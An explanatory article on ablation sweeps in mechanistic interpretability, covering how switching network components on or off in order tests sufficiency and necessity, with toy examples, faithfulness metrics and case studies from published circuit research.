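# Switching Neural Network Components On and Off in Order: Testing for Sufficiency and Necessity

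## What it means to switch components on and off in order

Ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. The experimenter switches off part of a network, runs the network again, and measures how much of a given behaviour remains. Switching many parts in a chosen order, and measuring after each change, produces a curve. Researchers use these curves to argue that a small set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour, and that the behaviour fails without them. A forward sweep starts with every part off and switches parts on, while a backward sweep starts with every part on and switches them off.

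### Components, ablation and a measured behaviour

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers take that total as their input.

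A component, or node, is any part of the network that an experimenter can switch separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of components or connections proposed as the part of the network that carries out a task. Some studies switch the connections between components instead of the components themselves because, as *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out, two circuits can have the same components but use different connections. To ablate a component, the experimenter replaces its output with a value that does not carry the information under study, such as zero, its average output over a dataset, or its output on another input.

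Experimenters also need to measure the behaviour as a number. For example, the sensible next word after the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A language model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The usual measure for this prompt is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so "Mary" is about 7.4 times as probable as "John" at a difference of 2, and the two names are equally probable at 0. A component that only makes names in general more likely raises both logits and doesn't change the difference, so the measure suits experiments on how the model picks the right name. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, apply the same measure to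 syllogisms. After "All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are", they subtract the logit of "humans" from the logit of "mortal".

### A score for every set of components

Let N be the set of all n components that the experimenter can switch, and let S be any subset of N. Define v(S) as the average of the metric over a chosen set of inputs when the components in S are on and all the others are at their off-value. Then v(N) is the score of the intact network and v(∅) is the score with everything off. Notation varies between papers. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses a symbol for the network that shows both the set and the intervention. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which studies networks with wiring taken from brains, uses a mask z of ones and zeros. Each connection weight W between neurons i and j becomes z(i) · W · z(j), so a connection is kept only if both its neurons are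 on.

A model with n components has 2ⁿ possible sets of components. GPT-2 Medium, the model that Kim and colleagues study most closely, has 384 attention heads, and so more than 10¹¹⁵ possible sets of heads. Nobody can measure v on all of these sets, so a sweep selects n + 1 of them.

A component can be "on" in two senses, and the choice between them can reverse a result. In the first, the component recomputes its output from whatever inputs reach it in the altered network. If the components before it are off, those inputs are abnormal and its output may be too. In the second, the experimenter records the component's output during a normal run and inserts that stored value, so the output is normal whatever happens upstream. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the distinction. Inserting a stored value is a hard intervention, which replaces the component's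 mechanism with a constant, whereas a recomputing component keeps its mechanism.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example of a small network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". If the network runs on random words but the neuron is set to its stored value from the normal run, the output is still "Prize". The head is transmitting a random word, but the neuron's stored value already includes the head's normal contribution. If the neuron instead recomputed its output with the head off, "Nobel" would be missing and the completion would fail. The neuron is therefore sufficient if switching it on means inserting its stored value, but not if it means letting the neuron recompute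 its output.

Recomputed and stored values are the same when components do not feed one another. Jenul, Schrunner and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Feature-Block Importance in Artificial Multiblock Neural Networks*, study networks whose inputs travel through separate branches that meet at a single layer, so switching off a branch at that layer does not affect the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that in a transformer, removing the k top-ranked components takes away inputs that lower-ranked components also use, so those components compute something new and the next ablation acts on a network that has already changed. From here on, v(S) is computed with components in S recalculating from their present inputs and components outside S fixed at the off-value.

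### Sufficiency and necessity

These definitions assume a fixed network, off-value, set of inputs, metric and threshold θ. A set S is sufficient if v(S) ≥ θ. A component c is necessary if switching it off alone takes the behaviour below the threshold, so that v(N − {c}) < θ, where N is the set of all components. A set R is jointly necessary if v(N − R) < θ, even if no single member of R is necessary. R is therefore jointly necessary exactly when the components outside it are not sufficient, so each measurement of v shows both whether the components left on are sufficient and whether those switched off are jointly necessary.

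A toy network shows the definitions at work. It has five components, A to E, and a simple rule for its score:

- 4 points if A and B are both on
- 4 points if C or D is on (both together still give 4)
- 2 points if E is on

The intact network scores 10 and the empty one 0. With a threshold of 8, {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are each sufficient, since each scores 8. Removing only A or only B leaves 6, so each is necessary. Removing only C or only D leaves 10, because the other still earns the 4 points, so neither is necessary by itself. Removing both leaves 6, so {C, D} is jointly necessary. Removing E leaves 8, which still meets the threshold, so E is not necessary. If the threshold is raised to 9, E becomes necessary and {A, B, C} is no longer sufficient, although the network has not changed.

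A sentence such as "these heads are sufficient" leaves out the conditions under which the result holds. *ApproxBrain* attributes a sufficiency result to the whole combination of model, intervention, metrics and evaluation protocol, never to the model alone. Even "removing a neuron" can mean holding its state at zero, blocking its outgoing signals or deleting it from the equations, and these can have different consequences. The threshold also matters in real networks, much as it does in the toy example. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested which subsets of a group of neurons could flip a model's answer. When the model only slightly preferred its original answer, many small subsets could flip it, often with no neuron in common. When the preference was strong, the subsets that worked usually overlapped. Someone who looked only at answers with a slight preference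 would conclude that hardly any neuron was necessary.

Definitions also differ between papers. Kim and colleagues count a circuit as necessary if ablating it lowers performance, with no stated threshold, which is a much easier condition to meet. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), which studies a model's input features rather than its internal components, calls a set ε-sufficient if the average prediction with only those features fixed is within ε of the original prediction. A set that scores far above the full network fails this test but passes the test v(S) ≥ θ. Such sets exist because some components, called suppressors, lower the measured score when they are on. The same paper calls a set "super sufficient" if all its supersets are also sufficient. This separate term is needed because adding components to a sufficient set can make it insufficient;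 *Through the Looking Glass* reports transformers in which keeping more components preserved less of the prediction.

Researchers must also choose what the metric compares a circuit's output with. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* uses the intact model's own answer, even when it is wrong. A circuit that corrected the model's errors would therefore score lower, which is appropriate if the aim is to explain this particular model. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit matches the full network's behaviour, and researchers often express it as a fraction of the full network's score. In the toy network, {A, B, C} has a faithfulness of 0.8.

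### The two sweeps as algorithms

Both sweeps need a priority order, a ranking c1, c2, …, cn that determines which component to switch next. The ranking may come from ablating each component separately, from gradients, or simply from position in the network.

```
FORWARD SWEEP
S ← empty set
record v(S)
for k = 1 to n:
    add ck to S
    record v(S)

BACKWARD SWEEP
S ← all components
record v(S)
for k = 1 to n:
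    remove ck from S
    record v(S)
```

Each evaluation runs the network afresh on the chosen inputs, with no retraining between runs. A forward sweep can stop as soon as the score reaches θ, and the components on at that point are a sufficient set. A backward sweep can stop as soon as the score falls below θ, and the components off at that point are a jointly necessary set. In the toy network, with the order A, B, C, D, E and a threshold of 8, the forward sweep stops with A, B and C on, and the backward sweep stops after switching A off.

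Published versions follow this pattern with small variations. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) runs a forward sweep on a particle-physics classifier, adding the six heads of a proposed circuit one at a time, from highest to lowest score on an earlier test. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) also starts with the highest-ranked heads, but keeps a head only if it improves the circuit's accuracy, and stops when the circuit comes within a tolerance of the full model. Because this method can skip heads, the final set may not be the top k heads in the ranking.

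### Why the starting point does not fix the test

For a fixed order, a forward sweep that switches components on from first to last passes through the same states as a backward sweep that switches them off from last to first. The direction of a sweep therefore only partly determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity.

After k steps, a backward sweep through the order c1, …, cn has switched off c1 to ck, so ck+1 to cn are still on. A forward sweep through the reversed order switches on cn first, then cn−1, and so on, so after n − k steps it has the same components on. Since v depends only on which components are on, the two scores are equal. This holds for every k from 0 to n, so the backward curve for an order is the forward curve for the reversed order, read from right to left.

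Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) apply the identity to pixels in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Inserting the k most important features of an image with d features is the same as removing the d − k least important. The starting state and the order together determine the test, and there are four combinations. The last column gives the toy network's scores from zero steps to five, assuming A is the most important component and E the least.

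| Start | Switched first | On after k steps | What the sweep tests | Toy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All off | Most important | The top k | Whether a few high-ranked components suffice | 0, 0, 4, 8, 8, 10 |
| All off | Least important | The bottom k | How much low-ranked components achieve without the top ones | 0, 2, 6, 6, 6, 10 |
| All on | Most important | All but the top k | How few high-ranked removals break the behaviour | 10, 6, 6, 6, 2, 0 |
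| All on | Least important | All but the bottom k | How many low-ranked components can go (pruning) | 10, 8, 8, 4, 0, 0 |

The four sweeps yield only two distinct curves. Adding the most important components first passes through the same sets as removing the least important first, and the other two sweeps also share their sets. An all-off sweep and an all-on sweep give different information when both take the most important component first. At step k, the first has only the top k components on and the second has only the top k off, so they measure complementary sets. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison with connections in four language models, using one ranking for both directions. Ablating the top 20 connections from the full model pushed faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, but the sets that could reproduce the behaviour by themselves were often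 large, and neither number could have been inferred from the other.

Pruning most often causes confusion because it starts with every component on but looks for a small sufficient set. *How to think step-by-step* (2024), a study of step-by-step reasoning in Llama-2 7B, removed the least important attention heads first and found that about 400 of the model's 1,024 heads retained over 90% of its original accuracy. This is a sufficiency result, because adding the same 400 heads to an otherwise ablated model would have produced the identical network. It provides little evidence about whether the accuracy depends on any one of those heads. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) turns heads off one by one in a loop to rank them, then goes beyond switching by permanently cutting the lowest-ranked heads out of the weight matrices.

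The starting point matters when a sweep stops early. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels in an image, because a heavily masked image no longer resembles the training data. With this limit, removing the least important pixels covers only the part of the curve near the intact image, and inserting the most important pixels covers only the part near the blank one, so the two procedures no longer share any measurements. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion over insertion for a similar reason. Deletion's early steps, which are the most informative, stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts from a black square. The same argument applies to networks, where the first steps of a forward sweep measure a model with almost everything ablated.

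### Names for the procedures

In what Kim and colleagues call cumulative ablation, they remove the circuit's heads from the full model, starting with the later layers. In cumulative addition, they put the circuit's heads back, starting with the earlier layers, while all other heads stay at their average values. The formula printed for addition does not match that description, because it subtracts only the circuit heads not yet added and so leaves every head outside the circuit on. Read literally, it would make addition the same as ablation in reverse, with the same scores and no independent evidence of sufficiency. The formula is probably a slip of notation, since their main text also defines sufficiency as keeping only the circuit's heads and ablating the rest.

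For images, the sweeps are usually called deletion and insertion, which Gevaert and colleagues trace to papers from 2015 and 2018 respectively. They add a label for the order, "most relevant first" or "least relevant first", which gives each of the four sweeps an unambiguous name. Jenul and colleagues use the terms knock-in and knock-out for something simpler. Knock-in gives one block of the network its real activations and sets all the others to their averages, and knock-out does the opposite. The changes don't accumulate from one block to the next, so knock-in amounts to repeating the first step of a forward sweep for each block in turn, and knock-out to repeating the first step of a backward sweep.

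Noising inserts activations from an altered input into a normal run, and denoising inserts normal activations into a run on the altered input. Only noising matches v(S), although *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes both in terms close to the two starting points. In its description, noising removes one component's contribution from an otherwise normal run, while denoising begins by noising all components until the behaviour is gone. If the experimenter noises everything outside S, the components in S recompute and the rest stay fixed, which is v(S) with the altered input supplying the off-values. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this test for confirming a circuit. Denoising S instead fixes the components in S at stored values and lets all the others recompute, so later components receive partly normal inputs and may recover.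 In the "Nobel Peace" network, denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but noising everything except the neuron destroys it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising are not mirror images, and the reversal identity does not apply to them.

"Forward sweep" and "backward sweep" are descriptive labels that no paper appears to have coined for these procedures. They are unrelated to the forward pass, in which a network computes its output, and to backpropagation, which computes gradients during training. The most similar methods are forward selection and backward elimination in statistics, which *Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2017) describes as among the oldest and simplest ways to choose variables for a predictive model. Forward selection usually starts with no variables and adds the one that improves performance most, while backward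 elimination usually starts with all of them and removes the one whose removal harms performance least. *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021) applies the backward version, under its existing name "sequential backward selection", to the heads of a translation model. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019) uses "head addition" and "head ablation" for a similar pair of searches, but it scores the syntax trees that a program extracts from the chosen heads rather than the network's own output.

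An ablation sweep leaves the trained weights unchanged, whereas variable selection in statistics fits a new model to each set of variables, so the coefficients of the remaining variables can adjust to compensate for a discarded one. Selection in statistics is also greedy, trying every remaining candidate before each step. A full greedy search over the 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium would take 73,920 trials, while a sweep along a fixed order takes 385 evaluations. A greedy search from the empty set may not follow the reverse order of one from the full set, because the two compare candidates with different sets of components active. The reversal identity applies only to a sweep and the exact reverse of its order.

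## The case for starting with everything off: testing sufficiency

An explanation of how a network does something should identify parts that can do it. Suppose a researcher claims that twenty attention heads pick the right name in the "Mary and John" prompt. If removing those heads makes the score collapse, the network needed them, but hundreds of other heads may have done most of the computation. The twenty heads may only keep activations in a range that later layers can handle. Running the twenty heads with everything else off tests the claim directly. If the model still answers "Mary", the heads can produce the answer by themselves, because no component outside the set has any information about which name is right.

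Starting with everything off also reveals components that have a backup. In the toy network, C and D back each other up, so an experimenter who only removed one component at a time would miss both. Switching on either one alone gives 4 points.

### Reading a forward curve

When only one component is on, the toy network scores 0 for A, 0 for B, 4 for C, 4 for D and 2 for E. A researcher who ranks the components by these scores will turn on C and D first, then E, then A and B. The forward sweep in the order C, D, E, A, B goes as follows.

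| Step | Component added | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | |
| 1 | C | 4 | +4 |
| 2 | D | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | E | 6 | +2 |
| 4 | A | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | B | 10 | +4 |

Each change in the score shows what a component adds to the set already on, and the same component could add a different amount elsewhere in the order. The curve has two plateaus with opposite causes. D adds nothing because C has already added the points that D could add, whereas A adds nothing because B is still off. The jump at the last step comes from A and B together, even though it appears when B is switched on. If A and B swapped places, the curve would be identical, but the jump would appear when A is switched on. A plateau is therefore a reason to test a component further rather than discard it. Switching on D without C would raise the score by 4 and show that the two are redundant, while switching on A would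 have no effect until B was also on.

With a threshold of 8, this sweep does not stop until all five components are on, although {A, B, C} would have been enough. This happens because the ranking relies on tests of single components. Those tests cannot detect a pair that only works together, so both members are placed at the end of the order.

### Late components and upstream work

A smaller example has two components in a chain. A reads the prompt, B reads A's output, and only B writes the answer. The full network scores 10. B's score with A off depends on what the experimenter means by "on".

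| Components on | Score if they recompute | Score with stored values |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

B resembles the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example. Its stored value already includes A's contribution, so B looks sufficient although it only passed that contribution on. Stored values favor late components in general, because they reflect everything upstream. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, an experimenter who restores stored values only has to restore a cross-section of the circuit, whereas one who ablates everything else has to leave the whole circuit intact. In the extreme case, inserting the stored output of the last layer restores any behaviour of any network without explaining how the network produces it.

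Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a real case of this kind. They studied how language models learn arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar", from examples in a prompt. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt reversed the right answer. They then ran the original prompt but, at the label tokens in every layer, inserted the vectors that attention heads had read from those tokens in the swapped run. This reproduced the entire change in the model's answer. It would do so in any transformer, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens, so this test could only check their code, not show anything about the model. A narrower insertion was informative because it could have failed. They inserted only the "value" vectors, which hold the content that the heads copy, in layers 21 to 29 of Qwen3-4B, and this reproduced 86% of the change.

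Causal tracing, an influential early method for language models, also uses stored values. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city that contains the Space Needle. They ran each prompt normally and saved every hidden state, the vector at one token and layer. They then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens that name the subject. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved state and let everything after it recompute. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points.

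States in the last layers at the final token also had a strong effect, which Meng and colleagues call unsurprising. Those states hold B's position in the chain. The effect of the states near the subject might have depended on later computation, so the researchers repeated the restoration while holding the MLPs at that token to their damaged values. The lowest layers then lost their effect, so that effect had depended on the MLPs above them. Causal tracing restores each state separately, so it resembles the toy network's single-component scores more than a full sweep.

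### From a curve to a number

Researchers usually compare rankings by the area under each curve, a practice that comes from work on image classifiers. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced a way to score the importance of each pixel and tested whether the scores reflected what the classifier used. Their insertion test starts with a blurred image, restores the real pixels from most to least important, and plots the probability of the predicted class. A good ranking makes the probability rise early, which gives a large area. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) extends the tests to models that predict a quantity instead of a class. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, however, the insertion area is biased toward rankings that spread importance widely over the image, because they bring in more of the secondary information.

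For circuits, researchers first normalise the score:

```
f(S) = (v(S) − v(∅)) / (v(N) − v(∅))
```

Here f(S) is the faithfulness of the set S. It equals 0 if S scores the same as a network with everything off, and 1 if S matches the full network. Subtracting v(∅) removes the score the network gets with no components on. The ratio can exceed 1 when S leaves out suppressors, and it becomes unstable when the full network scores barely more than the empty one.

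Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, build two measures from this ratio. They call them the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

```
CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk
CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk
```

Cₖ is the circuit that a method proposes when it may keep a proportion k of the network's connections. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. Mueller and colleagues test ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and estimate the integrals with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

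They use two measures because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the parts that help a model do a task, while others wanted to find every part with a strong effect, including those that hurt performance. The measures diverge when a circuit outperforms the full network. A circuit with f = 1.4 adds 1.4 to the CPR curve, where higher is better, and 0.4 to the CMD curve, where lower is better.

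Neither CPR nor CMD captures the shape of the curve. The toy curve 0, 4, 4, 6, 6, 10 has a CPR and a CMD of 0.5. The order A, B, C, D, E produces the curve 0, 0, 4, 8, 8, 10, which has the same CPR and CMD but reaches the threshold of 8 with three components instead of five. The integrals also give little weight to small circuits. As the formulas stand, circuits with 1% or fewer of the connections make up a hundredth of the range, while those with more than half make up half of it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds summary measures that weight small circuits more heavily, since the aim is usually to locate a behaviour in few components.

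A faithfulness score also needs a comparison with chance. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that randomly built circuits scored between about 0.1 and 0.2 on two multiple-choice tests, so a score in that range is not evidence of a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit ranked above its random sets.

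### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

A sufficient set of several hundred heads is hard to interpret, even if it passes every test. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to get smaller sets by training the model differently. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 weights was nonzero.

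Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task alone, with every other node fixed at its average activation over the training data. Each node is very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The search used gradient descent to adjust a mask over the nodes, penalising both errors and circuit size. They then looked for the number of nodes that just met a target loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token, which is in effect the point where a forward curve crosses its threshold.

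At equal task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar overall ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks the opening quotation mark and another that differs between single and double quotes. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

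The researchers also ran the opposite test. They ablated only the circuit's nodes, left the rest of the model on, and found that performance became much worse. The circuits were therefore jointly necessary as well as sufficient, since the rest of the model could not fully replace them. The sufficiency score, however, measures the circuit plus a small fitted correction. The pruned models often gave badly calibrated probabilities, so Gao and colleagues fitted a new scale and offset to the final logits before scoring. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

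### Isolating a circuit in a protein model

Protein models offer a very simple behaviour to test. ESM2-8M, a transformer with six layers and 8 million parameters, predicts hidden amino acids in a protein sequence. Proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine, and the model usually predicts methionine when the first position is hidden. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, used 63 real, shuffled, random and artificial sequences to look for the components responsible. They switched components off by setting their outputs to zero, either at the hidden position only or at every position.

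When Jedryszek and Crook ablated only at the hidden position, head 8 in layer 1 and head 8 in layer 6 stood out. The layer 1 head alone produced methionine in 50% of cases, the layer 6 head alone in 5%, and the two together in 100%. The layer 1 head helps build the signal that determines where the layer 6 head attends. When they injected both heads' outputs directly, so that the earlier head could not influence the later one, the rate was only 15%.

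However, ablating at one position is a lenient test, because the model still processes the other positions normally, including a special token at the start of the sequence from which the layer 6 head reads. The components being tested therefore receive the results of much of the upstream computation, as they do when an experimenter inserts stored values. In the stricter test, with everything off at every position except attention in layers 1 and 6, the model never predicted methionine. Switching three early MLPs back on at the start token, and limiting attention to the hidden position, raised the rate to 80.4%.

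In a related test, the model predicted methionine every time when the early MLPs were on at both the start token and the hidden position, but never when they were on at only one. This is hard to reconcile with the 80.4%, so the exact minimal set remains uncertain. Both tests indicate that the attention heads are not sufficient without MLPs.

The isolated circuit also made a mistake that the full model does not. When a later position was hidden, the circuit predicted methionine in 41% of cases, compared with 0% for the full model. It was sufficient for predicting methionine at the start of a protein, but not for limiting that prediction to the start. Hiding only first positions would not have shown this difference.

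Jedryszek and Crook conclude that other components normally outcompete the circuit at later positions. Zeroing most of a network could itself cause strange predictions, but they also found competition in the intact model. They hid the first position and followed it with increasingly long chains of the amino acid alanine. The logit for methionine stayed roughly constant while alanine's rose, overtaking methionine's at about nine or ten residues.

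### Can a mostly-off network be trusted?

A network with almost everything off is in a state it never encountered in training, and later layers may respond unpredictably. A set that contains the right mechanism may therefore fail because its inputs are too abnormal. A set may also pass only because of the value given to the components that are off. Petsiuk and colleagues recognised a similar risk with images. A classifier may report a balloon if the pixels restored to a plain background happen to form an oval, so they start from a blurred image instead.

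Gao and colleagues answer that abnormal activations matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that they should harm performance much more often than help it. If so, passing the test is good evidence that a set is sufficient, though failing it is ambiguous. This argument is convincing for a set that a researcher chose before running the test, but weaker for one that a search selected because it passed, since a search over millions of combinations can find the rare ones in which abnormal activations help.

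A 2026 replication posted on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, shows that this can happen. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The model had no reason to contain a circuit for this task, yet about 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed around 10 nodes for a comparable loss. Comparing a circuit with random sets of the same size would not reveal this problem, because the comparison controls for chance but not for the search's ability to find nodes that work.

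Some nodes also changed function once the rest of the network was off. In one circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation did not predict whether a sentence was a question. Another problem came from layer normalisation, which rescales the final vector before the model computes its logits. With few nodes on, the vector is smaller and the model scales it up more, so a weak push toward the right token becomes a strong one. Fixing the scale at its normal value led to much larger circuits at the same loss.

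The circuits could also fail on new prompts. One task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the pruning prompts always paired a male name with a female one. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the target loss. But when both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the original model gave it 81% on average.

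These results count against the search more than against testing a set of components alone. The replication mostly used zero ablation, which its author later thought might have made the circuits less faithful than mean ablation would have. The results still suggest that a sufficiency test should include prompts that differ in structure from those used in the search, and a nonsense task for comparison.

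Another check is to use the circuit to predict how the intact model will behave. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would inflate it. The intact model failed in both ways, closing long nested lists with too few brackets and closing a flat list with too many after a misleading comment.

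## The case for starting with everything on: testing necessity

A forward sweep can show that a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, but the intact network may produce it another way. A backward sweep starts from the intact network, which is the one people use, and changes it least in the first steps. It shows which components can be removed without losing the behaviour. If a researcher claims that twenty heads produce the right name in the "Mary and John" prompt, and the model still outputs it with those heads switched off, the explanation is at least incomplete.

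As in a forward sweep, a high score is easier to interpret than a low one. If the score stays high, the removed components were not necessary for the behaviour while the rest were on. A drop may mean that the behaviour depended on those components, or that the ablation disrupted the network in general.

### Removing components from the toy network

In the full toy network, removing A alone or B alone lowers the score by 4 points, removing E alone lowers it by 2, and removing C alone or D alone doesn't change it. Ranking the components by these drops gives the order A, B, E, C, D.

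| Step | Component removed | Still on | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | A, B, C, D, E | 10 | |
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | B | C, D, E | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | E | C, D | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | C | D | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | D | none | 0 | −4 |

C and D look irrelevant when removed one at a time because each backs up the other, but removing both lowers the score by 4 points. The sweep shows this drop only at the last step, when almost everything else is off. Removing B by itself also lowers the score by 4 points, but removing it during the sweep has no effect because A is already off and B can't contribute those points without A.

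### Three different claims about necessity

When the curve falls as components are ablated, researchers often call those components "necessary". They may mean that one component is necessary, that a set is jointly necessary, or that a ranking puts the most harmful removals first. A different part of the curve supports each claim.

Only step 1 of a backward sweep tests whether a single component is necessary, because everything else is still on. With a threshold of 8, the toy curve shows that A is necessary. B is necessary too, but the curve is flat where B is turned off. To test whether each component is necessary, an experimenter has to remove each one separately and restore it before removing the next.

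The point where the curve crosses the threshold gives evidence of joint necessity. Suppose the threshold is 5. No single removal takes the toy network below 6, so no component is necessary on its own. After three steps the score is 4, so {A, B, E} is jointly necessary. But it is not the smallest such set, because removing only A and E also leaves a score of 4. Removing all the components up to the crossing point is enough to break the behaviour, but some of those removals may have contributed nothing.

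*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble a language impairment such as aphasia, as judged by a classifier. The search used two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. In seven cases, the sets found on the two tasks shared some heads. Removing only the shared heads never produced the impairment on either task, and neither did removing only the heads found in just one of the two sets.

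Removing the two sets together produced the impairment on both tasks in just one case. A set of heads that contains a jointly necessary set can therefore fail the same test, perhaps because the further damage makes the answers abnormal in some other way.

To support a claim about the ranking, a researcher needs the whole curve and other orders for comparison. The toy network's scores, averaged over every possible order, are 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0. The ranked curve is lower than this average at step 1, equal at steps 2 and 3, and higher at step 4, and the two curves have the same area under them. The ranking correctly starts with one of the two most harmful single removals, but over the full sweep it does no more damage than a random order does on average. The order A, E, C, D, B does more damage, with scores of 10, 6, 4, 4, 0, 0.

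### From brain lesions to deleted pixels

Neuroscientists drew conclusions from brain damage long before anyone ablated an artificial network. In 1957, for example, William Scoville and Brenda Milner described the loss of recent memory after damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to judging claims in mechanistic interpretability, treats ablation as a direct counterpart of such lesions. It also contrasts a lesioned brain, which cannot adapt to permanent damage, with an ablated model, which never gets the chance to recalibrate.

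Brains can sometimes adapt to losing a large part. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites people who developed close-to-normal cognition after surgeons removed one hemisphere early in life. A network can't adapt this way during an ablation because its weights stay fixed. The result therefore shows what the network depends on now, and the network might still be able to relearn the behaviour without the missing part. Ablation also has an advantage over lesions, because the experimenter can restore the network and try another order.

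Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, applied similar reasoning to image classifiers. They wanted an objective way to judge heatmaps, which score each pixel's importance to the classifier's decision. For each heatmap, they altered the image regions from most to least relevant and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. On three image collections, the best heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. Heatmaps based on gradients or deconvolution did worse.

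The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues works in the same way and scores a ranking by the area under the curve. A sharp drop, which gives a small area, counts as a sign of a good explanation. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, deletion favours methods that pick out important regions sharply. Applied to a network, the same measure favours finding a few components whose removal quickly breaks the behaviour, which is different from finding all the components that support it.

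### Recent sweeps over attention heads

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) ran backward sweeps on 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to continue an abstract pattern written in words, such as AAABAAA followed by B, by choosing from four options. The researchers ranked the heads in five ways and set the outputs of the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20 heads to zero, and so on up to all of them. At each point they measured accuracy on 200 questions and compared it with the average accuracy for five random orders.

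| Basis of the ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal (percentage points) | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect on the right answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| How well the head's output reflects the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human brain activity on the task | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated items | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Attention to the item that differs from the rest | 0.3 at most | any |

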